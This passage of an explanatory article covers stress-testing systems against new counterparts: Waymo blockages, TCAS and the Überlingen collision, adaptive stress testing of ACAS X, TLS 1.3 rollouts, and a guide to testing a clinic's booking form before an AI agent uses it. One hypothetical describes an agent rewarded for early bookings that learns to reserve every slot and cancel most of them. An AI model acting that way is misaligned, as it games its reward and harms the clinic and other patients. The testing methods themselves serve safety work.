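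Reports to curl overwhelmed its maintainers over months, because many senders had independent reasons to write. Here a single event triggered all the requests. The difference matters to anyone who has to plan for the worst day. If each of N cars has a probability p of needing help at a given moment, the average number that need it is Np. How far the number strays from that average, measured by the standard deviation, depends on whether the causes are separate or shared:

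separate causes: √(Np(1 − p))

one shared cause: N√(p(1 − p))

If each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing help at any given time, the average number needing help is 10, whether they get into difficulty separately or all together. The standard deviation is about 3 in the first case and about 99 in the second. A company that can help 20 cars at once will almost never fall short if the cars get into difficulty separately. If they all do so together, it will have nothing to do 99% of the time and 1,000 cars to rescue the other 1%.

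The cars' caution and the convention human drivers follow when traffic lights are out can each work separately, so the main failure was in how they combined. A few cautious robotaxis would have been only a nuisance, and human drivers alone get through a power cut, though slowly. Waymo could have prevented much of the blockage by letting its cars cross dark junctions without asking an assistant, or by having enough assistants for a citywide event. It has since updated the cars to handle such junctions better.

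The new rules deal with only part of this. Dispatchers must now be able to reach a person within 30 seconds, but that person may have hundreds of other cars to move. A geofencing order would not have cleared the streets either, because the cars would have had to cross the dark junctions to get out. More usefully, companies must now report every time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human driver to move it, including whether several got stuck at once. The DMV had previously learned about such cases from social media and the news.

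### The safety record

Waymo responds to its critics mainly with its crash record, reporting 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Across all companies, NHTSA has received reports of 218 injury crashes and two deaths involving automated cars since 2021. Of the injury crashes, 183 caused only minor injuries and seven caused serious ones. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

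If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, they are a strong reason to keep its cars on the road even though they block junctions and collect parking tickets, because human drivers would replace many of those trips and injure more people. Waymo also looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, which is a fair comparison, judging by the five other cars in Austin.

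Crash rates leave out most of what went wrong in these cases, because a car that holds up a fire engine or enters a closed lane isn't counted unless there is a collision. Waymo notes that its cars' sensors were working normally when they passed the school buses and that nobody was hurt. That is reassuring about children already in view, but the law requires drivers to wait because a child may step out from in front of the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor on a passing car can easily see them.

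Waymo also keeps replacing the software that the record describes. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and the release that made them drive past school buses came out the next month.

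## Aircraft collision warnings tested by a learned adversary

Aviation software changes much more slowly than the software in a robotaxi fleet. In 2000, analysts began studying how one version of the software that warns airline pilots of imminent collisions performed in service. The standard for its replacement came out in 2008, and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, expected units to be in use two or three years later. A fault missed before release can therefore last for years, so engineers have a strong reason to search for faults beforehand. For the next generation of the software, they used a program that learned to cause near collisions in simulation.

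The existing system is TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It is a last resort when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart, and it does not depend on ground equipment. About once a second it sends a radio query, and transponders on nearby aircraft reply. It works out each aircraft's distance, direction and altitude from the replies.

TCAS gives two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory tells the crew to look for another aircraft. A resolution advisory, usually 10 to 15 seconds later, tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, but never to turn.

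### Seconds instead of miles

TCAS decides when to warn mainly by estimating the time until the two aircraft are closest:

time = range / closing speed

Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots (nautical miles per hour) are 6/600 of an hour, or 36 seconds, from meeting. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the traffic advisory comes at 48 seconds and the resolution advisory at 35, so these crews would already have had the traffic advisory and would get the resolution advisory one second later. The thresholds are shorter closer to the ground, down to 15 seconds for a resolution advisory.

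If the aircraft are only half a mile apart but closing at 10 knots, the formula gives 180 seconds. The crew would hear no resolution advisory for almost two and a half minutes, when the other aircraft would be less than 600 feet away. The FAA cites such slow approaches as the reason for adding a minimum distance, which ranges from 0.2 nautical miles at low altitude to 1.1 at high altitude. Within that distance, the aircraft meet the range test however slowly they are closing.

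The minimum distance also helps if a slow, close intruder suddenly turns. If a turn at half a mile raises the closing speed from 10 to 200 knots, the time left drops from 180 seconds to nine. In 2024 slides, the FAA describes the calculation as a straight-line projection, so the estimate doesn't account for a turn until the turn begins.

TCAS also checks altitude and issues a resolution advisory only if the aircraft are at nearly the same height or soon will be.

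### How two devices choose opposite directions

Before it issues an advisory, TCAS calculates how far apart the aircraft would pass if its own aircraft climbed and if it descended. It normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can reach its target separation, between 300 and 700 feet, without doing so. If both aircraft have TCAS, the devices coordinate:

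1. The first device to detect the threat picks a direction, for example up.
2. It sends the other device a message that restricts it to downward advisories.
3. The other device picks down and sends a matching message back.
4. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the device with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

The pilots then switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. If T is the warning time, d the pilot's delay, a the vertical acceleration and r the vertical speed the aircraft should reach, the height gained is

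r(T − d − r/(2a))

TCAS is designed for pilots who respond within five seconds and accelerate at a quarter of the force of gravity until they are climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second). With 35 seconds' warning, this response moves the aircraft about 710 feet vertically. If the pilot takes 15 seconds to respond, the aircraft moves only 460 feet. With a five-second response but only nine seconds' warning, it moves about 60 feet.

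If the other aircraft moves the opposite way, the separation doubles. If it moves the same way at the same rate, there is no gain at all. The advisory therefore depends on several assumptions about others:

- The other aircraft has a working transponder and reports its altitude correctly.
- Pilots react on time and with the expected strength.
- Both crews obey.
- The other aircraft does not manoeuvre in a way that defeats the advisory.

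Designers also tuned TCAS in millions of simulated encounters, so its balance between missed dangers and false alarms suits traffic like that in the simulations. The FAA reports that TCAS cuts near collisions by more than 90%, though it also causes a few.

Real pilots have repeatedly broken these assumptions. They disobeyed most advisories to reverse a climb or descent, so a later version first issues some converging aircraft an advisory to slow their climb or descent. When the device announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", the correct response was always to reduce vertical speed, but some pilots increased it. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". The designers could adapt the software to pilots in both cases because years of radar data and pilots' reports had revealed the problem.

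### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both while also handling a late arrival on a second screen and frequency. Maintenance work had disabled the direct telephone lines and a visual alert that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to call Zurich.

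BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators, gives times that produce this sequence, in seconds before the collision:

- 50: Both devices issue a traffic advisory.
- 43: The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend.
- 36: The Tupolev's crew start to descend. At the same moment, their device tells them to climb and the Boeing's device tells its crew to descend.
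- 33: The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory. The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down.
- 29: The controller repeats the instruction.
- 22: The Boeing's device tells its crew to descend faster.
- 13: The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller misses the call because another aircraft is transmitting on the other frequency.
- 8: The Tupolev's device tells its crew to climb faster.
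- 0: The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board die.

The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, but only the Boeing's crew followed theirs. The other crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft would very probably also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS.

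The Tupolev's crew had some reason to put the controller's instructions ahead of TCAS. Their manual called visual lookout and correct execution of controllers' instructions the most important protection against collision, and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. International rules also allowed pilots to use their judgement.

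### The advisory takes priority

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had recommended the opposite in 1997 training guidance, which told pilots to follow the advisory if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. ICAO (2002) reminded its member states of this guidance after the accident. BFU found the guidance clearer than ICAO's formal procedures, but partly inconsistent with them.

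A near-collision over Japan in January 2001, 17 months before Überlingen, had already shown the danger. The crew of a Boeing 747 ignored an advisory to climb and kept descending, while the crew of a DC-10 obeyed an advisory to descend. FlightGlobal (2003) reports that the aircraft came within 10 metres of each other, and that the pilots avoided a collision with violent manoeuvres because they could see each other. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) traces its review of the rules to the Japanese investigators' report on this incident, dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision in Germany.

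ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2004). Pilots must now respond to a resolution advisory at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft (ICAO, 2003). They must follow it even if a controller tells them otherwise, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

TCAS has priority over the controller because two coordinated devices exchange their planned maneuvers, while a controller may not know that either has issued an advisory. Most controllers learn of an advisory only when a pilot reports it by radio, and at Überlingen the controller did not hear that report.

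Engineers also changed the device in response to findings by European researchers, and a 2009 report by MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes tests of the change. Earlier software could reverse an advisory, but it did so poorly when one aircraft disobeyed and both were climbing or descending together. Version 7.1 recognises this pattern and can tell the obedient crew to go the other way. In effect, the device now checks one of the assumptions behind its advice. Older versions remain legal in some airspace. *Follow the TCAS RA*, a bulletin from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, still urges crews to follow every advisory, even if they believe they can see the other aircraft.

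### A tester rewarded for near collisions

The incidents over Japan and Überlingen, which injured or killed many people, exposed this weakness. Engineers can search for others in simulation, but they need a faster method than random trials, because almost every random encounter ends safely.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, let a learning program search for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS. The learned party here is the tester. The collision warning system is fixed, much like the poker programs that learned exploiters attacked. Each search works as follows:

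1. The simulator places two aircraft on courses likely to bring them close together, using a statistical model of US air traffic based on radar recordings.
2. At each step, the tester picks a number that sets the simulator's random choices. These choices determine how each pilot turns, climbs or changes speed.
3. The simulator reports how likely those actions were, how close the aircraft came and whether there was a near collision, defined as less than 100 feet apart vertically and 500 feet horizontally.
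4. The tester receives a reward based on these reports.
5. It repeats the encounter 2,000 times, returning more often to choices that led to high rewards but also trying new ones. It keeps the best sequence, which engineers can replay exactly.

The tester needs no access to the warning system's code. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator, which models sensors, aircraft and pilots, is too complicated for the tester to control every part directly, so it picks random-number seeds instead.

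If p₁, p₂ and so on are the likelihoods of the pilots' successive actions, the total reward is

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ + B, if there is a near collision

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ − m, if there is not

where B is a bonus and m is the distance by which the aircraft missed. The miss distance guides the tester towards a collision before it has found one. With a large enough bonus, it first looks for any near collision and then for the most likely one, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods.

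Suppose one near collision involves ten actions, each with a probability of one half, for a joint probability of about one in 1,000. Another involves nine actions, each with a probability of 0.9, and one wild dive with a probability of one in 10,000, for a joint probability of about one in 26,000. The tester ranks the first higher because it is about 25 times as likely, even though most of its actions are individually less likely.

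Lee and colleagues compared this search with random simulation, giving both the same amount of time on a laptop. Over 100 encounters, random simulation found no near collisions within any time limit they tried. The learning search found more when given more time.

The simulated pilots always obeyed advisories, responding to the first after exactly five seconds and to any later change after exactly three. The tester could make them turn or change speed at any time, but it controlled their vertical movements only until they began to respond. It could never make a crew keep descending against an advisory to climb, so it could not have found a collision like the one at Überlingen.

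### ACAS X against TCAS

Human experts wrote the rules of TCAS. A computer produced most of the logic of ACAS X by calculating which advisories work best in a statistical model of encounters, but the finished logic is as fixed as that of TCAS. ACAS X did better than TCAS on every measure in large random simulations by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which Lee and colleagues cite.

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
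|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions per million, first set (6 million encounters) | 218 | 174 | 20% |
| Near collisions per million, second set (75 million encounters) | 436 | 363 | 17% |
| Near collisions per million, third set (100,000 encounters) | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |
| Aircraft alerts in 293,101 encounters | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversed advisories in the same encounters | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

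A new system can be better on average but worse in some situations. To find those situations, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with the older TCAS, using the same starting position and random numbers. The tester received a reward for a near collision with ACAS X and an equal penalty for one with TCAS. It searched 2,700 encounters and returned the ten highest-scoring sequences from each.

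Of these 27,000 sequences, 28 contained a near collision with ACAS X. When the researchers reversed the roles, 39 contained one with TCAS. The number of encounters is a better guide, because one encounter can supply up to ten sequences. The near collisions came from ten encounters for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 20. The difference agrees with the random simulations but adds little to their evidence that ACAS X is safer on average. The search was more useful for showing where each system fails.

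### What went wrong in the encounters

In the tests of ACAS X alone, the tester found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Many depended on the pilot's five-second delay in responding to an advisory. In one, the first aircraft received an advisory to climb while it was above the second, but it dropped below the second before its pilot responded. The pilot then climbed towards the second aircraft from below. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilot's delay in responding to the new one left too little time to avoid a near collision.

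Other failures involved fast turns towards the other aircraft, or a sudden climb or dive just as the two were about to pass. In some, a pilot manoeuvred sharply in the wrong direction during the delay before obeying the warning. Most of these failures needed several unusual events to happen together.

With three aircraft, the tester found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some came from a flaw in the coordination messages, which pass between only two aircraft at a time. An aircraft can receive one message that rules out climbing and another that rules out descending. Normally this happens to only one of the three, which stays level while the others move around it. In these near collisions it happened to all three, so none moved out of the way. The developers of both systems already knew about this flaw and were working on it. The tester found it without being set up to look for it,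 which is good evidence that the method detects real design faults.

The comparison also showed that one of ACAS X's main advantages, waiting longer before alerting, has a drawback. The delay avoids many unnecessary alarms but leaves less time to react when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. In one failure, both aircraft were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet a second, nearly three times the rate of a normal avoidance manoeuvre.

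TCAS more often failed by reversing its advisories too late. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude just as TCAS issued its first advisories, so obeying them brought the aircraft back together. TCAS reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and the reversed manoeuvres led to a third crossing and a near collision. ACAS X avoided this by issuing its advisories slightly earlier and keeping to them.

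The researchers reported their findings to the ACAS X team, and the results became part of the system's safety case. RTCA, the American body that writes the technical standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

### Likely for whom?

This kind of search can't prove that a system is safe. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters where the tester found no near collision, there may have been none, or the tester may have missed one. Mathematical verification can rule out failures completely, but only in models much simpler than this simulator.

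The more serious limit is that the tester estimates how likely a failure is from a model of how people have flown in US airspace. Lee and colleagues repeatedly describe the failures as extremely rare in practice. Setting priorities by likelihood is sensible for human pilots. Making ACAS X warn earlier about sudden dives would cause more false alarms in ordinary traffic, and pilots who hear many false alarms may stop obeying the warnings.

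A learned autopilot could behave differently from a human pilot. Suppose a failure requires three unusual actions, and the autopilot takes each of them 100 times as often as a human does. If the actions are independent, the failure becomes 100³, or a million, times as likely. The tester would still rank the failure by its probability with human pilots, and might discard it in favour of one that the autopilot never causes.

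Ordinary autopilots have already produced a mild version of this problem. According to the FAA, modern autopilots save fuel by climbing and descending fast until they are close to their assigned altitude. When another aircraft is flying level just beyond that altitude, TCAS can wrongly predict a collision and issue an unnecessary advisory. Many airlines are reluctant to have their crews intervene. A learned autopilot rewarded for saving fuel might climb and descend even faster, towards the high vertical speeds at which ACAS X performed worse than TCAS.

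A learned pilot could also fit the system's assumptions better than people do. One that always obeyed and responded instantly would move about 840 feet in 35 seconds, compared with 710 for a human who takes five seconds to react. Failures that depend on the delay, such as the triple crossing, would probably become much rarer. But a developer would have to build in obedience or reward it. If training rewards only short flights without collisions, the agent might learn to hold its course because TCAS moves the other aircraft out of the way, much as one driving policy apparently learned to rely on simulated cars that always braked.

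The statistical model can come from recorded data or from experts' judgement. If a pilot has never flown among other traffic, there are no radar recordings of it to learn from, and experts would have to guess what habits its training will produce.

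## How to test a deployment environment before a new agent enters it

Lee and colleagues tested collision warnings against human flying habits because human pilots would use them. Testing for a learned agent requires searching a different range of behaviour, usually across several counterparts at once. Engineers in road safety, software testing and internet security have worked out most of the necessary steps, though rarely for AI agents.

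Suppose a company is about to release an agent that books medical appointments for its users. One of the places it will book with is a small clinic, where patients fill in a web form and a receptionist phones each of them to confirm.

### Step 1: Write down what the counterpart assumes

Developers of self-driving cars have had to make their assumptions about other people unusually explicit. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that no car can avoid every accident, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape if a neighbour swerves into it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), has a more modest aim, which is that the car should never cause an accident. This requires limits on what other drivers can reasonably do. When one car follows another, the smallest safe gap is

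vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. The other four letters are the assumptions: the rear car's response time ρ, the hardest it might accelerate during that time (a), the least it will brake afterwards (b), and the hardest the front car might brake (B).

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The safe gap is then about 29 m. If only B is wrong, and the front car actually brakes at 10 m/s², its stopping distance is 5 m shorter than the formula allows for, and the rear car hits it at about 25 km/h.

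Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, reviewed the formula and doubted that any braking limit holds for every car, since owners can fit better brakes or tyres. They also found that the formula misses crashes that happen while both cars are still braking, because it compares only where they stop. If the rear car in the example could brake at 10 m/s² and the front car at only 5 m/s², the formula would give a safe gap of zero. The rear car would need about 2 m, because it gets closer before its better brakes take effect. The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car can, but the formula doesn't include that condition.

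The engineering association IEEE published a more general list of assumptions in April 2022 as the standard IEEE 2846. The standard goes through common driving situations one at a time and lists which movements of each kind of road user matter for safety and need a limit (IEEE, 2022). For a car following another vehicle, the list includes how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, and for a pedestrian crossing the road, it includes walking speed and response time.

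Choosing the values is harder. A review that accompanies the standard lists measured pedestrian speeds, including an average of 1.5 m/s at one type of crossing, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers in one study and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for runners in others. The last figure is about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record, and a car that assumed someone might run into the road that fast from any kerb would have to drive extremely slowly. German rules set one such value by letting developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².

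Under IEEE 2846, behaviour is reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Nobody has measured such rates for an agent that has not been released, so its developer has to estimate them from trials. IEEE's working group warns that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system or cover errors in perception and prediction.

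The clinic's list might include these assumptions:

- Each patient has at most two open requests.
- Patients cancel no more than one request in ten.
- Whoever answers the phone knows why the patient wants an appointment.
- No more than 50 requests arrive in a day.

The clinic can check the numbers against last year's records. The clinic has probably never thought about who answers the phone, because until now it was always the patient or a relative. The list should also state what happens beyond each limit, such as whether the form rejects a third request or leaves it to the receptionist.

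### Step 2: Generate behaviour outside those assumptions

An annex to IEEE 2846 uses the limits to define a range of test cases, and testers choose physically possible combinations within that range. These tests check whether a system works when its assumptions hold, but before a new agent arrives, testers also need to know what happens when those assumptions fail.

The method that takes the least effort is *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program random input until something breaks. In 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported that random characters could crash or hang between 25% and 33% of the standard utility programs on each of several versions of Unix. Programmers had used these tools every day, but mostly with sensible input.

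Purely random input rarely gets far into a program that checks what it receives. If the clinic's form requires an eight-digit date in the coming year, a random eight-digit string has about one chance in 274,000 of passing. Testers therefore write generators that produce mostly valid input with something odd in it, and language models can now write many of these generators. In November 2024, Google reported that AI-written fuzzing programs had helped find 26 new vulnerabilities in open-source software. One was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and had probably been there for two decades.

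Fuzzing is good at finding crashes because they are easy to detect, but it is much less useful for failures that look like normal operation. For example, forty valid bookings under one name could fill a clinic's week without producing an error message.

To find such failures, testers need agents that use the form properly but for different purposes. One example to follow is DeepMind's Melting Pot, released in 2021, which tests trained agents by placing them in games of cooperation and competition with unfamiliar agents. For the clinic, testers would reverse the roles, keeping the counterpart fixed and varying the agents. One agent might look for the earliest appointment, another insist on a particular doctor, and another resubmit its request whenever the page is slow. Small differences in behaviour may matter a lot, as with the altered enemy scripts in StarCraft.

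A varied population still misses some weaknesses, as it did in the rock-paper-scissors experiments. Testers can look for the rest by training an agent to exploit the counterpart, as poker researchers did. They can use the list of assumptions to define part of the agent's reward. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) trains an agent to create dangerous traffic situations and includes the RSS distance in its reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) combines RSS with adaptive stress testing, the method that found failures in ACAS X.

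If the clinic's testers rewarded an agent only for getting the earliest possible appointment, it might learn to reserve every free slot and cancel all but one. This behavior would break the assumptions about open requests and cancellations, though nobody had told the agent to harm the clinic.

Some of the failures that such an agent causes are unavoidable, and testers shouldn't count them against the counterpart. *ScenePilot* (2026) addresses this problem for driving by calculating a limit based on what braking could physically achieve. This limit is tighter than the RSS distance, which allows for a delayed response and weak braking. In the earlier example, removing the response time alone reduces the gap from 29 m to 15 m. A test at 20 m would violate RSS but still give a quick enough driver a chance to stop. Similarly, a small clinic can't serve 10,000 requests a day, but its form should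 be able to turn most of them away without losing those from its own patients.

### Step 3: Run the trials in a replica

Testers can't try all this on the clinic's real form, because real patients would lose appointments. After incidents such as the false murder tip, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Researchers have built several replicas in which AI agents can practise. REAL, released in 2025, copies 11 widely used websites, including some for shopping and travel. TheAgentCompany imitates a small software firm, with internal websites, files and a chat system in which language models play the agent's colleagues. Both include what an agent needs for its tasks, such as working pages and realistic data.

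Benchmarks are less suitable for testing an agent's counterparts, because they are built to grade the agent. REAL's websites are deterministic, so they respond to the same actions in the same way every time. This makes scores comparable but hides faults that depend on timing or on how busy a site is. Simulated colleagues also don't have other work competing for their time, as real colleagues do.

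A replica of the clinic would need a copy of the form, a calendar that other patients are filling at the same time, and a model of the receptionist. The model could start from the clinic's records of how long calls take. A short phone drill with the real receptionist on a separate line would probably be more informative than a conversation with a language model playing the part.

A replica that reproduces past records can still be wrong about a new agent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts one driving policy's accident rate with an error below one in a billion. A new policy might, with a probability of one in 100 million, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. This would raise the accident rate by ten times the simulator's known error. The simulator may not model this confusion, since the old policy never caused it. Similarly, the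 clinic's records contain many calls with patients but none with an agent that doesn't know where the pain is.

### Step 4: Work out what a clean result proves

Suppose the agent makes 3,000 bookings in the replica without a failure. If each booking fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n bookings is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

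(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If n independent trials produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This limit is the solution for p of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. Even at that rate, an agent with a million users who each make two bookings a year would cause 2,000 failures a year.

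The number of trials needed quickly becomes impractical for rare and serious failures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that society might accept self-driving cars if they caused one death per billion hours of driving. Showing this by the 3/n rule would take three billion hours without a death. They equate a billion hours with about 30 billion miles, so the test would cover about 90 billion miles. Waymo's fleet would need more than 850 years to drive that far at its late 2025 rate of two million miles a week.

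A shorter test could easily miss a dangerous car. A car that caused deaths at ten times the target rate would still have a 37% chance of driving 100 million hours without causing any. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that changing even one line of code creates a new system, which needs new trials.

The 3/n rule also requires independent trials. If the 3,000 bookings are 30 cases repeated 100 times with trivial changes, the effective sample may be closer to 30, and the bound closer to 10%. The rule covers only the behaviour that testers sampled, so a test of daytime bookings doesn't bound the failure rate for an agent that phones at night.

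An upper limit on the failure rate can't be calculated from the number of attempts in an exploiter's search, because the exploiter chooses each attempt in light of earlier ones. When an exploiter failed to beat a chess program, for instance, the number of games it had played couldn't be used to limit the estimate of how often another opponent would win.

If testers see exactly one failure in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. If they repair the fault, they can't claim the other trials as a clean run. They have to start counting again because the repair has changed the system.

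### Step 5: Keep counterparts tolerant after release

Tests go out of date as agents change. Internet engineers faced a similar problem when they introduced version 1.3 of TLS, the encryption protocol that protects most web traffic.

In older versions of TLS, a browser opened a connection by naming the newest version it supported, and the server replied with the newest version they had in common. A server should therefore have been able to handle a version that didn't exist when its software was written. Sullivan reports in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* that many measurements found over 3% of servers disconnecting when a browser offered version 1.3, instead of replying with 1.2. The fault had caused no trouble before because browsers had never offered 1.3.

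The engineers got around this by making the browser's first message look like TLS 1.2 and listing version 1.3 in an extension, an optional part of the message that older servers mostly ignored. But when Chrome and Firefox enabled TLS 1.3 for some users in February 2017, many connections still failed. This time the cause was *middleboxes*, devices in company and mobile networks that inspect traffic between browsers and websites. Some middleboxes required fields that earlier versions had always included but TLS 1.3 had removed.

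The solution was to put the old fields back, even though they no longer had a purpose. Rescorla (2017), in *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment*, tested this on about 160,000 Firefox users. Each browser tried each version five times, and a version counted as failing only if all five attempts failed. The table combines these results with Sullivan's.

| Trial | TLS 1.2 failures | TLS 1.3 failures | TLS 1.3 with old fields |
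|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox to Cloudflare, early 2017 | 2.2% | 3.9% | not tested |
| Chrome to Gmail, early 2017 | 1.7% | 7.7% | not tested |
| Firefox to Gmail, late 2017 | 1.58% | 2.91% | 1.63% |

The remaining difference between 1.58% and 1.63% is small enough to be chance.

Browsers could have used the simpler workaround of retrying with an older version whenever a connection failed. They had done this when TLS 1.2 came out, but it let an attacker on the network fake a failure and push both sides back to SSL 3.0, a much older protocol. In 2014 researchers published a serious flaw in SSL 3.0, known as POODLE. The workaround, meant to accommodate faulty servers, exposed most of the web to it, including connections to servers that worked correctly.

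*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) describes a way to expose intolerant servers sooner. GREASE reserves a set of values that will never be given a meaning, and browsers randomly include some of them in the lists of options they send. A correct server ignores any value it doesn't recognise, but a faulty one fails immediately, so its developers can find the mistake before it spreads.

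The values have to be random because developers might otherwise write an exception for one of them. But if a browser picks new values for every connection, it may fail once and succeed on the next try, and then nobody notices the fault. Benjamin therefore suggests keeping some choices fixed for a period, such as one software release. Browsers also shouldn't retry without the reserved values, since this would also hide the fault.

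Web companies have since begun moving to encryption keys that should resist quantum computers. Ahmad (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for Post-Quantum Compatibility*, found that about 0.34% of servers failed when they received such a key. This is roughly a tenth of the failure rate for TLS 1.3's original version number, and Ahmad partly credits GREASE, but the comparison is loose because the two changes tested different parts of the server software. About 0.32% of servers also mishandled a fallback in which the server asks the browser to try again with another kind of key. The TLS 1.3 standard requires this fallback, but ordinary connections seldom use it.

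Random values can't reveal every fault. Sullivan describes an encryption library, still present in some printers, that used the number 40 for an experimental extension. TLS 1.3 later used the same number for its keys, and the printers failed. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, add that GREASE exercises only a small part of what a real change requires, and that its value outside TLS remains unproven. They prefer frequent real use, as with email software, which encounters new kinds of header so often that it has to cope with them.

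The booking agent could apply the same idea by adding to each request a harmless extra field that the clinic's form should ignore. But fake appointment requests would create work for the receptionist. For procedures that involve people, an announced drill is probably the closest safe equivalent.

### Step 6: Release in stages, with a way to stop

Browser developers tried the quantum-resistant keys in stages. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, enabled an early version only for websites with certain names, then in Chrome 92 extended it to all domains beginning with "a". Faulty network devices cause many kinds of error that are hard to recognise from users' complaints, but a user who has trouble only with websites beginning with "a" provides a useful clue. The trial uncovered faults in devices from one manufacturer and possibly a second, and Chromium disabled the feature by default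 in the next two versions.

Developers spent several months testing a later version of the keys on 10% of users of Chrome's regular release. In *Intent to Ship*, a discussion of the planned full release, one participant reported that the early problems were largely fixed and argued that only a full release could reveal more. Enabling the keys for all desktop users in Chrome 124 then exposed existing bugs in several middlebox products, according to Google's *Advancing Our Amazing Bet on Asymmetric Cryptography*.

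Spreading the trial thinly may have helped hide those bugs. In an office of 20 people with a faulty firewall, a 10% trial would affect about two, who might blame their own computers. The booking agent's developer might learn more by starting with every user in one town than with a few users in every town. Clinics in that town would experience the full effect without any impact on clinics elsewhere.

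Releasing an agent to a few users at every site can hide overload. Suppose a clinic receives 40 requests a day and can handle 50, and the agent will add 20 once every user has it. If one user in ten has the agent, the clinic gets two extra requests and notices nothing. Its backlog will start to grow without limit only once about half the users have it. A developer who releases an agent this way should multiply the extra load per user by the planned number of users before expanding, even if no clinic has complained.

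The 3/n rule gives a rough guide to how fast to expand. After n bookings without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so a next stage with k times as many bookings should have no more than 3k failures on average. That is up to about six failures if bookings double and about 30 if they increase tenfold. This estimate holds only if the new users and clinics resemble those in the previous stage.

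Affected parties also need a way to stop the problem themselves. Chrome had a setting that let company administrators disable the new keys until their network suppliers were ready. The clinic could have a similar setting on its form that tells agents to stop and refer their users to the phone line. Each request should also carry an agent label, which the Philadelphia tip lacked, and a contact at the developer.

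A contact is useful only if somebody detects the problem. Thomson and Pauly recommend automated error reports, and suggest turning off automatic recovery during development because it can hide faults. If a clinic's form rejects an agent and the agent tries another clinic without reporting the error, it may serve its user well, but neither the first clinic nor the developer will learn that the form is broken.

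### Who should test, and who should pay?

The servers that rejected TLS 1.3's version number violated a written standard, so their owners were responsible for repairing them. Browser developers still did much of the work, because users expect websites to keep working after an update. Sullivan argues that middlebox makers don't deserve all the blame either, because developers often test against the traffic they see, and TLS had kept much the same format for about 20 years.

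A counterpart's supplier can take a long time to fix a fault. Versa Networks' *Chrome 124 may break SSL handshake* describes a firewall that dropped connections if parts of the browser's enlarged first message arrived in the wrong order. Chrome 124 came out in April 2024, and Versa released its permanent fix in March 2025. The workaround was to disable the new keys in the browser.

The clinic has a stronger case than those server owners because it has violated no standard. It built a form for patients, and the agent's developer is about to change who uses it. This is a good reason to charge the developer for testing. The developer also chooses the release date, profits from the agent and can spread the cost over the agent's users.

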